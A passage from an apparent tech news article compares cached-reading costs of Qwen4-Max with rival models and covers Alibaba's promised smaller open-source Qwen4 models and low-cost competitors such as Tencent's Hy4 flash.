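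Qwen4-Max is also cheaper for repeated questions about a large archive. If each of 1,000 questions requires the model to read the same 500,000 tokens from the cache, the reading costs about $37.50 with Qwen4-Max, $75 with Gemini 4 Neon and $200 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These prices don't show how well Qwen4-Max reads contracts or archives, so a company should first compare the models' answers on a sample of its own documents. Schock adds that companies handling personal data should check where Alibaba's servers are and which data-protection rules apply.

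### Smaller Qwen4 models

At the launch, Alibaba promised smaller open-source Qwen4 models but gave no dates. These could lower customers' costs more than another price cut would, because other companies could host them and compete on price, and customers with suitable hardware could run them without paying by the token. The smaller models will need separate tests, since Qwen4-Max's 43 points depend partly on its size.

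The new models will also face competition at the low end. Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5's 36 points at a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Tencent released a low-cost model, Hy4 flash, on the same day as Qwen4-Max. TechNode reported that Hy4 flash cut task costs by 95% in Tencent's own tests.
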